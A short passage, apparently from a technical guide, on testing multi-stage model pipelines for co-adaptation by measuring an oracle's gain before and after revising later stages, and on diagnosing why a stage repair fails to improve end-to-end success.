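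To test for co-adaptation, the team measures the oracle's gain twice. The first measurement uses the later stages as they are. The team then revises those stages' prompts, or retrains them, using oracle inputs on separate tasks, and measures the gain again. If the second gain is much larger, the later stages had adapted to the old mistakes. In the earlier example, the expert plans would start to help once the coding stage stopped holding out data a second time. For a fair comparison, the team also needs to run the revised stages without the oracle, because revision may help them with ordinary input too.

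When a real repair fails, the experimenter can compare the repaired stage's outputs with the oracle's. If they are no closer to the oracle's than before, the repair itself didn't work, as seems to have happened with the router. If they are clearly closer but end-to-end success hasn't risen, the problem is more likely in the later stages, or the comparison rewards something those stages don't need.
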